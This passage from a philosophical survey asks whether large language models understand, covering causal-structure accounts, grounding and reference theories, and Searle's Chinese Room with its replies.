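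Mitchell and Krakauer apply this picture to concepts, which they describe as mental models of categories, situations, events and one's own internal states. In their view, human understanding develops through compact models with clear causal dependencies. For example, Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions with circles moving on circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton derived the motion from gravity. They mention a long-standing complaint that quantum mechanics gives physicists an effective way to calculate without conceptual understanding. In 2022 they thought language models had much the same shortcoming, though they left open whether correlations on a huge scale might amount to a new, non-human kind of understanding.

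### Observing, intervening and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Suppose air pressure is low with probability 0.3, a barometer always shows the pressure correctly, and the probability of a storm is 0.8 when the pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise.

Questions of association are about what one observation tells us about another. If the barometer reads low, the pressure is low, so

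*P*(storm | barometer low) = 0.8.

Questions of intervention are about what happens when someone changes something. Suppose a child opens the case and forces the needle to "low" without looking at the sky. The needle no longer carries any information about the pressure, which is low with probability 0.3 as before. Writing "do" for the forced change, we get

*P*(storm | do(barometer low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

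This is also the overall probability of a storm, so forcing the needle makes no difference to the weather.

Counterfactual questions are about how a particular case would have gone if something had been different. Yesterday the barometer read low and there was a storm. If the child had forced the needle high, the storm would still have come, because the pressure and the storm's other causes would have been the same. Another counterfactual question is whether the storm would have come if the pressure itself had been high.

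The probabilities given above, including the one for the forced needle, fit more than one answer. If any day that would bring a storm at high pressure would also bring one at low pressure, the chance that yesterday's storm would still have come at high pressure is 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. If high-pressure storms need conditions that prevent low-pressure ones, the chance is zero. Choosing between these answers requires knowing how pressure and other conditions combine to produce a storm.

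Observations alone can't settle the effects of interventions either. In a world where the needle controlled the air pressure and the pressure controlled the storms, people who only watched would record exactly the same frequencies as we do, but forcing the needle low would raise the chance of a storm to 0.8. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, cite the causal hierarchy theorem, a general result that purely observational data cannot uniquely determine causal conclusions without added causal assumptions.

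A system that answers 0.8 to both the first question and the second has learnt that low readings and storms go together, but not that both depend on the pressure.

### Manipulation and compression

Daniel Wilkenfeld has made two proposals about what makes a representation good enough for understanding. The first, in *Understanding as Representation Manipulability* (2013), is that a person understands something if they have a mental representation of it that they could modify in small ways to help them draw useful inferences about it or act on it. The context determines which modifications matter and how useful the results must be. For example, a visitor with a map can cross out a closed street and plan another route. A memorised list of turns gives the same route on an ordinary day but doesn't help when the street is closed.

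In a later paper, Wilkenfeld argues that someone can have such a model without believing that it gives the right explanation. In the example, which Hannon discusses in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, a skilled investigator named Richard correctly suspects that faulty O-ring seals caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode. He then sees so much false evidence from a cover-up that he is only about 30% confident in this explanation. He still has a detailed model of how the seals could have failed and destroyed the shuttle, and Wilkenfeld thinks he understands why it exploded. Hannon is doubtful, because Richard would give the wrong cause, or none, if someone asked him.

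The case matters for machines because philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Chen and colleagues point out that many accounts treat understanding as a kind of knowledge, which philosophers usually take to require belief. They suggest extending these accounts to representations that are not beliefs but have similar causal content. If Wilkenfeld is right about Richard, this extension has few drawbacks. If Hannon is right, a system that can work through an explanation also needs some state that counts as taking the explanation to be true in order to understand it.

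Wilkenfeld's second proposal, in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), is roughly that one person understands something better than another if the first can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. By this standard, EQUATION, who has a short formula for falling objects, understands them better than LOOK-UP, who has a table of separate distances.

However, compression alone doesn't guarantee a causal model. The rule "the chance of a storm is 0.8 if the needle is low and 0.1 if it is high" is short and fits every day when nobody touches the needle. A causal model also has to include the pressure, which makes it slightly longer without making it more accurate on those days. Wilkenfeld could reply that the causal model generates more useful information because it also covers days when someone forces the needle. That reply is reasonable, but it depends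 on counting answers to what-if questions as useful, so compression supplements the what-if test rather than replacing it.

### World models

Researchers often use the term "world model" for the kind of representation these accounts require. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, define world models as causal abstractions of things and processes in the world that preserve their structure. A model of a room might leave out the colour of the furniture but keep the positions of the walls and chairs. In mathematical terms, the match is a homomorphism. Suppose that *h* takes each state of the world to a state of the model, *F* gives the next state of the world, and *G* gives the next state of the model. The structure is preserved if

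*h*(*F*(*w*)) = *G*(*h*(*w*))

for every state *w*. Letting the world change and then looking up the new state in the model gives the same result as looking up the old state and letting the model change.

Yildirim and Paul add that a person with ordinary knowledge uses this match to produce answers. People know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball because they have a model of how objects move and react to forces. A system may also have what Yildirim and Paul call instrumental knowledge, the ability to give good answers across many tasks by whatever means. They asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, about the ball and the box ten times, and it was right every time. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it was wrong eight times out of ten. The change of words would hardly affect someone who used a model of the objects. Yildirim and Paul suggest that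 GPT-4 might have been comparing how plausible the phrases sounded, which would work less well for rarer phrases.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) defines the requirement of use more precisely. Its example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner from camera images. The network uses a world model if its computation passes through a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, that is enough to determine how the robot moves. Further conditions rule out trivial cases. For instance, if the camera already supplied a floor plan, finding one inside the network would not show that the network had computed it.

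### Three tiers of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the broader idea that understanding means grasping connections, of which causal ones are an important kind. They distinguish three tiers of understanding and tie each to a form of internal organisation that researchers can look for.

Conceptual understanding requires features that each connect the different ways one thing can appear. A feature for low pressure, for example, should respond to "the barometer is falling", to "a deep depression over the Atlantic" and to the same news in French. It should respond most strongly to low pressure, not to weather in general. The model must also use the feature to produce its answers.

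State-of-the-world understanding requires a model to connect its features in ways that correspond to facts. Some connections are fixed in training, as when the feature for Marie Curie activates the one for physicists. Others must change with the situation, so the model has to keep an up-to-date record of it. Othello-GPT, a small model, does this for the positions on a game board. Similarly, a model reading a series of weather bulletins would need to register that the pressure over Ireland was low this morning and has since risen.

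To have principled understanding, a model needs a compact circuit that computes the right answer for a whole class of cases, including cases outside its training data. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that stopped relying on memorised sums and learnt a general method for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. They exclude a general-purpose circuit that merely completes repeated sequences, because it doesn't connect facts under a principle.

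The tiers make it much easier to investigate whether a model understands, because a model can reach the third tier for one task and rely on memorised phrases for another. However, they don't match Pearl's levels exactly. A circuit that computed the chance of a storm from the needle would be compact and would work for any barometer in ordinary use, but it would fail as soon as someone moved the needle by hand. For a causal subject, the principle that a circuit embodies must also get the direction of causation right.

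### Can text teach causes?

If watching a barometer can't reveal what forcing its needle would do, a system that learns only from text may seem even less able to learn about causes. Zečević and colleagues argue that language models are not causal and are at best "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements from their training data. A person can learn that temperature falls with altitude by measuring both in many places and inferring the relation, or by reading about it in an encyclopedia. They think what we mean by understanding comes from the first way and is missing from the second.

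Zečević and colleagues are more persuasive when they explain how models can nevertheless get causal questions right. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.791 in one dataset. The correlation alone doesn't show whether chocolate helps. But someone who reads that national wealth explains both can work out that handing out chocolate will not produce laureates. The text is observational data, but its content is a causal fact. Zečević and colleagues call this a correlation of causal facts. They describe it as a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, since the causal assumptions the theorem requires can themselves appear in the data.

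Pearl accepts this point. Mackenzie (2023) reports in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* that Pearl said the old restrictions no longer hold for language models, because text "may contain information on levels two and three". A report of a drug trial, for instance, describes what happened when doctors gave the drug to some patients and a placebo to others. Pearl also asked ChatGPT a counterfactual question. A captain signals, two riflemen fire, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire? After some prompting, ChatGPT explained that the second rifleman's shot would have killed him anyway.

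Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He expected that it would need prompting from scratch again for a problem with the same structure but a different subject, such as inoculation. Changing the subject is a good way to tell recitation from a model, because someone who has grasped the structure of the firing squad problem should recognise it elsewhere.

Zečević and colleagues ran some tests of this sort on models that are now several generations old. They asked, for example, whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% of 20 such questions correctly, and all of them when the prompt included worked examples. The later GPT-4 needed no examples, but the questions had been public before its training and may have been in its data. In another test the causes had invented names, such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Without examples, GPT-3 got none of these six questions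 right and GPT-4 got all of them. GPT-4 can't have read about Quabs, so it was not repeating a causal fact from its training data. But it may have learnt only how sentences about causal chains usually continue, which would not help it with the barometer.

The parrot charge is therefore stronger as a claim about how a particular model produces its answers than as a claim about the source of its information, since the second claim would also count against people. Most people know that smoking causes cancer because someone told them, and Pearl compares language models to pupils whose teachers learnt from books. Zečević and colleagues even say that, for a model to be causal with respect to a given question, it doesn't matter where the causal fact came from. On a causal-structure account, understanding depends on whether the model has combined the facts it read into a structure that yields answers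 nobody wrote down.

Experience of intervening doesn't guarantee this either. Pearl points out that a program can learn by playing chess that one move works better than another, and still be unable to infer anything about a move it has not tried. It also can't work out what would happen if it combined two actions it had only tried separately. He says it would need a causal model for both.

### Is a structural match too easy to find?

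A different objection is that matching structures are everywhere. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out, against Bertrand Russell, that any collection of things can be arranged to have any given structure if it has enough members. For example, three books on a shelf can stand for the pressure, the barometer and the storm. We can define a relation that holds only between the first book and the second, and between the first and the third. The books then have the same structure as the weather example, but nobody would say that the shelf understands storms. If having parts that match the target were enough for understanding, almost anything would count as understanding almost any target.

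Nicholas Shea replies in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that the system must exploit the match. The relation between its internal states must affect how it processes them, and the corresponding relation in the world must affect whether its actions succeed. Shea's example is the rat's place cells, each active in a particular location. Cells for nearby locations tend to activate one another, and rats seem to use these patterns to plan routes. The match between co-activation and distance helps explain why the routes are short. The relation between the books explains nothing, since removing the first one has no effect on the other two.

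Beckmann and Queloz adopt a similar condition for language models, requiring that a feature help cause the relevant behaviour in a way that explains the model's success. Intervening on the feature is the natural test, but a 2025 result shows that such tests can be too easy to pass.

To test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers propose a map between the network's activity and the algorithm's steps. They then take the activity mapped to one step in a run on one input, insert it into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as it should if the network is carrying out the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network passes this test for any algorithm. They also found that, with a flexible enough map, language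 models with random weights, which had learnt nothing, perfectly matched an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence.

The map had performed the computation that the models could not. This doesn't refute Shea, because the untrained model was not already exploiting a relation that only an elaborate map can extract. But it means that a successful intervention is weak evidence of exploitation unless the map is simple. Many researchers require a linear map, which blocks the proof. Sutter and colleagues warn that models may encode some things non-linearly, and they see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. But they found that as training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, which one would expect if the structure were increasingly in the model itself.

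Shea's condition also suggests looking at mistakes, because if a model relies on an internal structure, errors in that structure should cause particular errors in its behaviour. A model that represents storms as depending on the needle should do well on ordinary days but wrongly answer 0.8 when someone forces the needle low. If researchers could find that dependence inside the model and change it so that storms depend on the pressure instead, the answer for the forced needle should fall to 0.31, while the answers for ordinary days should stay the same.

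## Grounding accounts: understanding as connection to the world

Grounding accounts hold that a system understands a word or a subject only if its internal states connect in the right way to the things they are about. Philosophers and computer scientists call this connection grounding. The way the states depend on one another isn't enough to tie them to one subject, because many subjects could share the same structure. A model of the weather therefore needs something that connects its state for storms with actual storms.

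### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up one string of characters leads only to other strings, so the learner could memorise the whole book without finding out that one string means "horse". Harnad used the example to illustrate the symbol grounding problem, which is the problem of explaining how symbols that a system handles purely by their shapes can be about anything, except in the minds of people who interpret them.

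Harnad wrote about programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Language models compute with vectors instead, and training gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that this doesn't remove the difficulty. Placing "horse" near "donkey" relates two words to each other, but not obviously to any animal. They ask whether a model's states could have original meaning (their term is "intrinsic"), which a state has without anyone interpreting it. That meaning can still depend on facts outside the system, such as what caused the state.

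In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about text-trained models. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one castaway. Then the other castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would fail, because it has never seen the objects involved and can only reuse patterns from earlier messages.

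Their argument is roughly this:

1. A text-trained model learns only from linguistic form, that is, from words and their arrangement.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. (Bender and Koller have in mind what a speaker intends to communicate.)
3. Nobody can learn that relation from form alone.
4. So a text-trained model cannot learn meaning.

Some critics deny that meaning always involves something outside language, as Piantadosi and Hill do for words like "postage stamp". More often, critics dispute the claim that form alone is not enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the arrangement of words often follows the arrangement of things. In "Veni, vidi, vici", for example, the verbs follow the order of the events. Patterns across a large body of text also reflect which things people encounter together and how they categorize them.

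Language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, which counts against the prediction that the octopus would fail. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore change the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. The octopus's messages still seem to mean nothing apart from what the castaways read into them. This version is harder to refute only because it no longer predicts any failure, and it depends entirely on the reader's intuition about the octopus.

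### Five things called grounding

People use "grounding" for several relations, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. Sensorimotor grounding links the word "coconut" to what a system sees, feels and does, such as the look of the husk and the effort of cracking it. Relational grounding links it to other words, such as "palm" and "fruit". Two people achieve communicative grounding when they make sure they use the word for the same things, perhaps by asking whether the green ones count. Epistemic grounding links the word to a store of information, as when a chatbot looks up coconuts in a database. Referential grounding links the word, or a state inside the system, to coconuts themselves.

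Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only referential grounding bears on whether a model's states are about the world. A mental image of a coconut is another representation, so something must make it an image of a coconut. If it is one because it resembles a coconut, then that resemblance, rather than the image's link to the word, connects it to the world. Other words and database entries also need something to give them meaning, and speakers can coordinate their words only if they already have meaningful thoughts to coordinate. Logical words such as "and" are a partial exception, because their meaning may consist entirely in inferences. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

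Harnad, who had proposed sensorimotor grounding as the solution, replied to Coelho Mollo and Millière in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings. He had only skimmed their paper, but his reply exposes a weakness in their classification. Harnad holds that "apple" is directly grounded for a person who can recognise and handle apples, which is a relation to apples and not just to images of them. He agrees that the problem is about reference but disagrees about what secures it.

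Referential grounding is also not enough for understanding. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges, but nobody thinks they understand edges. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore take no position on whether language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks why their conclusion matters if it isn't evidence of understanding. The conclusion would at least remove an objection. If a model's states can be about coconuts, a sceptic needs some other reason to deny that the model understands coconuts.

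### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can refer to things they know very little about. In one of Kripke's examples, many people know of Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind had discovered first. These people still refer to Peano when they use his name, although their belief about him is false. Their use of the name is connected to him through a chain of speakers that goes back to those who first gave it to him.

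Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models in 2024. According to Millière and Buckner, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's ignorance and errors need not stop its words from referring, as long as the model counts as part of a linguistic community with the right causal history. For example, the model got the name "Peano" from text written by people who were already referring to Peano.

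Kripke added that a speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they learnt it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and then gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. It is unclear whether language models can have such intentions. Steffen Koch argues that the models don't need them, because developers design models to reproduce the patterns in their training text, and this preserves the earlier use of a name. Jessica Pepp rejects the requirement altogether. She argues that mechanical repetition can pass reference on, citing children's early use of language and cases in which people refer to something involuntarily.

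Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald defend what they call bibliotechnism, the view that a model is a cultural technology, somewhat like a library, and that its sentences are meaningful because they derive from what people wrote. They also raise the problem that models can apparently introduce new names, for instance for parts of a picture they have just made out of typed characters. Nobody has used the name for that part before, so the model has no earlier reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model does intend to name the part, if attributing intentions to it is the most manageable way to explain its behaviour. Pepp suggests that a more primitive capacity to have a particular object in mind might be enough.

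A speaker can inherit a name's reference while knowing very little about what it refers to, so inherited reference shows little about understanding. Someone who has overheard the name "Peano" once can refer to him and understand almost nothing about him or his axioms. If mechanical repetition is enough, a tape recording of the name may refer to him too. Inherited reference better supports the claim that a model's sentences are about the world than the claim that its internal states are.

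### Functions fixed by training

To show that internal states can be about the world, Coelho Mollo and Millière use a theory that philosophers developed mainly for animals. The theory starts from the two conditions that probes and interventions test: a state carries information about something, and the system uses that information.

These two conditions do not allow for error. In Millière and Buckner's example, flies usually cause a certain state in a frog, but bees occasionally cause it too. We want to say that the frog sometimes mistakes a bee for a fly. But if the state means whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee" and is never wrong.

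The usual solution adds a condition about function and explains function by history. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump blood, because that explains why animals still have hearts. If the frog's state exists today because it helped earlier frogs catch flies, its function is to indicate flies, and when a bee triggers it, it misrepresents the bee as a fly. Learning can select states in the same way evolution does.

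Text-trained models get their information about the world indirectly, through people who encountered things and wrote about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that most people's connection to enriched uranium is just as indirect. It is harder to show that a model's states have the right function. Patrick Butlin raised the concern that training on next-word prediction keeps whatever helps a model predict text, so the functions it produces seem to concern only text. For example, a model trained on a series of novels would keep states that track where the characters are, even though the characters don't exist.

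Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer relies on the later training that developers give to chatbots. Suppose a model produces two answers about uranium enrichment. Answer *a* is that it raises the proportion of uranium-235, and answer *b* is that it lowers it. Human judges, choosing only by accuracy, prefer *a*. One common method, direct preference optimisation, then adjusts the model to reduce

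−log σ(β[*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)]).

Here *r* of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before this stage of training, β is a positive constant, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the model shifts towards *a* and away from *b*. Internal states that carry information about uranium persist because they help the model produce answers like *a*. On this theory, they thereby acquire the function of carrying that information. A model that still gets some facts about uranium wrong is misrepresenting uranium, which it could do only if its states were about something.

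However, the formula contains no term for uranium, only for the answers and the judges' choice between them. If the judges shared a mistake about uranium, training would reward the mistake. A sceptic could say that the states have the function of tracking the judges' opinions, which brings back the problem of the fly and the bee. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries are misguided when we treat representation as a scientific notion that helps explain behaviour. Researchers could then look at cases where the facts and the judges' opinions differ, and see which better explains what the model does.

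Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as this later training should make the difference between meaning and no meaning, since models were already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states mean anything are separate questions, since very simple animals have meaningful internal states. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that the procedure changes a model's internal representations much. He notes that earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities without it. His objection is weaker than it looks, because a state can acquire a function by surviving selection unchanged, but someone would still have to show that the state survived because of the information it carries.

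Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can sometimes predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. Predicting the next word would be a state's immediate function, and tracking the situation would be a further function that explains its success. They expect this only in limited domains, and their best example is Othello-GPT. They could reply to the example of the novels that no real people caused the text about those characters, so the states don't meet the condition on information.

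The appeal to history has an odd consequence, which Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. Suppose someone sets the values in an untrained model at random, and by coincidence they exactly match those of a trained model. The two models would give the same answers to every question, but only the trained model's states would be about anything. The duplicate's states could acquire meaning fairly quickly with some training. Someone who finds this difference between the two models hard to believe has a reason to prefer an account based on a system's present structure or abilities.

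### Images, tools and robots

Many current models process images, use tools or control machines. Harnad thinks a language model that was also an autonomous robot, able to recognise and handle things, might mean what it said. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such contact with the world is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning, because meaning depends on how training selected the model's states.

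CLIP, for example, was trained to match pictures with captions. Because its training rewarded only correct matches, its states have no obvious function of tracking anything beyond pictures and captions. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks requests down into simple actions for the robot to perform. The developers did not train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's failures would not change the model.

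RT-2 is a better candidate because its developers trained it to turn images and instructions into movements that achieve a goal. In 2026, looking back on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière added Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, whose training links perception and action to success. A state that tracks a cup's position might persist in such a model because it helps the robot grasp the cup.

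Tools can provide a similar standard. A computer program either runs or crashes, whatever anyone thinks of it, and developers can reward a model for writing programs that run. This training shapes the model's internal states, but merely giving a finished model access to a search engine does not. Tools also make it harder to identify which system has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it belongs to the model, to one module, or to the combination of model, memory and tools.

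### Can the connection be second-hand?

Harnad accepts that most words get their meaning through other words. He and his colleagues studied the structure of dictionaries and found that about 1,000 words were enough to define all the rest. But a learner must ground those words in something other than definitions, or the definitions will be circular. People who have been blind from birth can learn a great deal about colours from sighted people. In a Skywritings post, Harnad attributes this to their own experience, which has already grounded enough words for them to make sense of the rest. He argues that ChatGPT has no such starting point, so its words have meaning only for its users.

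Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, makes a similar argument against the computer scientist Christopher Manning. Manning thinks that understanding meaning is understanding networks of connections between linguistic forms. For example, if someone has never seen or heard a shehnai but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, the word already has some meaning for them. Durt replies that the description helps only because the person already understands some of the words in it. Even babies who know no words may understand something of what the people around them are doing.

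Durt distinguishes a word's co-text, which is the text around it, from its context, which also includes the situations in which people use the word. Models have only co-text. But the patterns in co-text come from people using words in real situations, and Durt thinks this is why models can compensate remarkably well for the context they lack.

Harnad agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that an indirect connection must lead back to some direct contact with things, but they disagree about whether that contact has to be the system's own. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model can be connected to apples through a chain that leads back to people who have handled them, although they concede in their 2026 post that the model's complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from the biological case.

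The entries in Harnad's Chinese dictionary lead back to people who had seen horses, but this doesn't help the learner work out which string means "horse". A causal chain might make a system's internal state be about horses without letting the system tell a horse from anything else. If understanding "horse" requires being able to recognise one, Harnad's demand for direct contact is reasonable. It is less reasonable for "mortgage", which people mostly learn about through language.

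Lisa Miracchi Titus argues that language models' behaviour is best explained by their sensitivity to the statistics of text, not to meaning. But an explanation in terms of statistics and one in terms of meaning can both be true. A sailor who reads a barometer responds to the weather by responding to the position of the needle. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly hold that a model may track the world through patterns in text. Titus's explanation is most convincing when an irrelevant change in wording makes the answer wrong, as it did when GPT-4 was asked to balance a "sphere" and a "cube" instead of a ball and a box.

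### Degrees of grounding

In 2024 the philosopher Holger Lyre argued that grounding comes in degrees and has three dimensions. Roughly, functional grounding depends on the role a state plays within the system, social grounding depends on the system's place in a community that uses the language, and causal grounding depends on the connection between the system's states and things in the world. Lyre thought language models show at least basic evidence of all three, and concluded that they understand, in an elementary sense, the language they generate.

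By these measures, a text-trained chatbot might have rich functional grounding, some social grounding from its conversations with people, and only a long, indirect causal connection to coconuts. A warehouse robot that knows twenty words could have direct contact with boxes but very little functional or social grounding. Describing the two systems this way is more informative than asking which is grounded, but it doesn't settle whether strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another. Harnad would say that no number of connections among words can replace direct contact with what some of them refer to.

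### What a model's internal states could reveal

Suppose researchers find a feature in a text-trained model that responds to many different descriptions of coconuts, in several languages. Suppose also that changing the feature changes the model's statements about coconuts in a sensible way.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, this is good evidence that the model has information about coconuts and uses it, but it doesn't show why training kept the feature. The accidental duplicate would pass the same tests. Researchers could learn about the feature's history by comparing saved copies of the model from different stages of training. For example, they could check whether the feature became more influential once developers started rewarding accurate answers.

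Errors offer another kind of evidence. Millière and Buckner describe a model that writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe classifies the model's internal state for the subject as plural, and shifting that state towards singular corrects the verb, the model probably made the mistake because it misrepresented the subject's number. But researchers need a theory of what the state is supposed to track before they can call it mistaken. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that what it is supposed to track may not be a human concept. The feature that researchers call "coconut" might track something useful for prediction that only roughly coincides with coconuts.

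On the views of Mandelkern and Linzen and of Pepp, a model's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts even if researchers found no such feature. Koch would look at how developers designed the model to continue existing uses of the word. Lederman and Mahowald's proposal about new names depends on the best explanation of the model's behaviour, and internal evidence could help identify that explanation.

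Harnad and Durt could accept everything the researchers found and still describe the feature as a sophisticated relation among words. On Harnad's view, a robot would provide better evidence if the same state responded to the word "coconut" and guided the robot's hand towards coconuts, so that disabling the state disrupted both. Titus's statistical explanation would be less convincing if the feature still tracked coconuts when familiar wording suggested something else. For Lyre, the discovery would be evidence of functional grounding, and also of causal grounding if the feature belonged to a world model. It would be little evidence of social grounding, which depends on how the model and its users treat each other's words.

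## Accounts that require consciousness or original meaning

Some philosophers could grant that a language model answers well, has an accurate internal model and is causally connected to the things it describes, such as coconuts, and still deny that it understands anything. Some of them think the model lacks original meaning, the kind that doesn't depend on an interpreter. A stop sign has only borrowed meaning, because it means "stop" only if people read it that way. Others think that understanding requires conscious experience, or caring about getting things right.

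### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument for a view of this kind comes from the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025). He was responding to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could use stored information about restaurants to answer no, although the story doesn't say so. Searle rejected what he called "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands, but he had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

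Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing some back. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he returns "answers" and the rules "the program", but he knows none of this. He also answers questions in English about English stories. Eventually, his Chinese answers look as good to the people outside as a native speaker's, and as good as his English ones, yet he understands only the English stories.

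The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle later gave a more general version of the argument. Programs are purely syntactic, meaning that they manipulate symbols according to their form. Minds have semantic content, meaning that their thoughts are about things, such as rain. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics, so running a program is never enough by itself to produce a mind. Searle called the premise about syntax a "simple logical truth", which the Chinese room is meant to illustrate. He allowed that understanding comes in degrees but held that the computer has none.

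Searle accepted that machines can think. Brains are machines, he said, and they think because their biology has the causal power to produce understanding. Martians made of different stuff might have the same power, just as a chemical other than chlorophyll might support photosynthesis. But he argued that running a program can't guarantee that power, because the same program can run on very different materials. Searle did not say which properties of neurons matter, so engineers can't use his account to tell whether a chip has the power to produce understanding.

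### The systems, robot and brain-simulator replies

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer. The whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system, but he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

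Searle's not understanding Chinese doesn't show that nothing in him understands it. Jack Copeland points out that modules in our brains solve equations that let us catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole asks what would happen if people sent in Chinese questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't describe Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, that person has different memories and opinions from Searle, and a mind that depends on Searle's work.

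Searle thought that this kind of reply begs the question, because the only reason to suppose that a second mind exists is that the answers are right, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He added that his stomach also processes information under some description, and nobody thinks it understands anything. This is a fair reply to someone who claims that a second mind exists, but Cole needs only the possibility of one to show that Searle's own ignorance of Chinese proves little. Searle's argument then has to rest on the general premise about syntax.

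The robot reply is that a computer connected to cameras and limbs could understand. Searle took this as a concession that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols come from a camera and others move the arms. He doesn't know this, so to him they are just more symbols. Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that a man in a robot's head is the wrong kind of causal link between the symbols and the world. Fodor thought other kinds of link might work.

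*Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (Chalmers, 1992) explains why such objections didn't persuade Searle. For Searle, the relevant kind of meaning depends only on what is inside a thinker. If his brain were in a vat, he could have the same thoughts, although most of them would be false. On this view, no connection to the world can supply that kind of meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow original meaning to depend on a system's history and surroundings. Much of the disagreement between Searle and defenders of grounding is therefore about what meaning is.

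In the brain-simulator reply, a program reproduces every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argued that, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet, the network copies only the form of the brain's activity and not its power to produce understanding.

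Searle now relies on the intuition that plumbing can't understand, as well as on what he himself would know. Cole tries to counter that intuition by imagining a woman whose neurons are each conscious and think only in Chinese. The neurons might find it absurd that together they produce someone who understands English, but they would be wrong.

### A running program is a causal process

Chalmers parodies the premise about syntax with an argument about cakes: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. This confuses the recipe with the baking. Likewise, a stored program does nothing, but a running program is a physical process in which some states cause others.

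In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers sets a strict condition for a physical system to run a program. If the program requires state A to lead to state B, the system must be such that it would go into B if it were in A. The same must hold for every transition in the program, including those that never come up. A wall doesn't meet this condition just because its molecules happen to pass through a matching series of states.

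Chalmers can also use the definition to answer the rainstorm objection. Being a storm requires air and water, so a simulation of a storm isn't one. Other properties depend only on the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, so any system with the same pattern has them, whatever it is made of. Chalmers thinks most mental properties are of this kind. This is easiest to accept for belief and learning, if their causal roles define them.

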